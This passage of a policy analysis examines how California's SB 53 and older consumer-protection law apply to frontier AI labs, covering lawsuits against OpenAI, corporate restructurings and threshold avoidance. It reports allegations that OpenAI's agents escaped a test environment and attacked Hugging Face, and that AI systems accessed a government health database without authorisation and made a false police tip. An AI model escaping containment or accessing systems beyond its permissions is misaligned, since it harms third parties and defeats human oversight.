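Once SB 53's reporting duty turned out not to apply, officials used general law instead. On 4 August a group of states wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation and demanded records (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

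The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company had assured the public that it strictly controlled these tests. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

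In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws are in some ways broader than SB 53. They have no compute or revenue test, so Bonta could bring the same claims against a lab like Alder, which SB 53 doesn't subject to penalties. He can also ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. But the Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that a single SB 53 violation can cost. The state is also asking for any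 profits from the alleged practices.

The larger drawback is that the suit came four months after the attack, and the state had to subpoena information that a reporting duty might have delivered within 15 days. When California Attorney General Bonta's office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), it objected that the public was bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face bore part of that cost because it had to detect and stop the attack itself.

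In November, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Their complaint lists incidents including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits seek court orders, not damages, so even if they win, the owners of the affected systems would need to bring their own claims to recover any losses.

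### Restructurings, mergers and hiring deals

Several AI companies have changed their corporate structure, but there is little sign that a safety law was the reason. The most prominent example is OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which turned the business into a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, under the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta's office negotiated an agreement with the company during the process. The usual explanation for the restructuring is that OpenAI needed a structure that investors would finance. It did not change OpenAI's status under SB 53, because the company's revenue was far above $500 million either way. Bonta has now sued both entities.

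Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection shows how companies can structure deals to avoid a different kind of law, merger control. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Microsoft didn't buy the company, so the deal looked less like a merger that competition authorities would review. Britain's competition authority reviewed it anyway, decided in September 2024 that it counted as a merger, and cleared it.

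The deal is evidence only about merger rules. Microsoft may have wanted to avoid a long review, or just to get the people without the rest of the business. Either way, it would have gained nothing under the frontier laws, which didn't exist yet and would count Microsoft's own revenue. The case does show that an authority with the power to examine a deal's substance isn't bound by its form. SB 53's undefined term "control" gives California a weaker basis for doing the same.

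Other deals have made labs more likely to owe the full duties. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined company in February 2026. Under the affiliate test, the group's rocket and satellite revenue now counts towards xAI's total, so xAI would be a large frontier developer even if it sold no AI. A lab that wanted to stay below $500 million would have avoided both deals. The owners clearly cared more about money and computing power than about the comparatively tiny cost of a safety framework.

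### How much the lack of cases proves

The lack of evidence of restructuring only weakly suggests that companies don't restructure, mainly because SB 53 is less than a year old and the other two state acts haven't taken effect. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The coverage rules may also change soon, so labs have little reason to reorganise around the current threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

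Avoidance would also be hard to see. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, which had to meet easier environmental rules than a passenger car. Anyone could inspect that car in a showroom, but nobody outside Alder can inspect its training runs, and Alder doesn't have to publish the total number of operations. If it releases a powerful model without a transparency report, outsiders will see only that the document is missing, as in New York City. They won't know whether Alder stayed below 10^26 operations for ordinary reasons, reduced the run to avoid the law, miscounted, or broke the law.

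Journalists, watchdogs and attorneys general have concentrated on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, none of which could escape the revenue test without giving up most of its business. But the labs with the most to gain from escaping it are those with large training budgets and perhaps $300 million to $600 million in sales, and their contracts and training plans rarely make the news.
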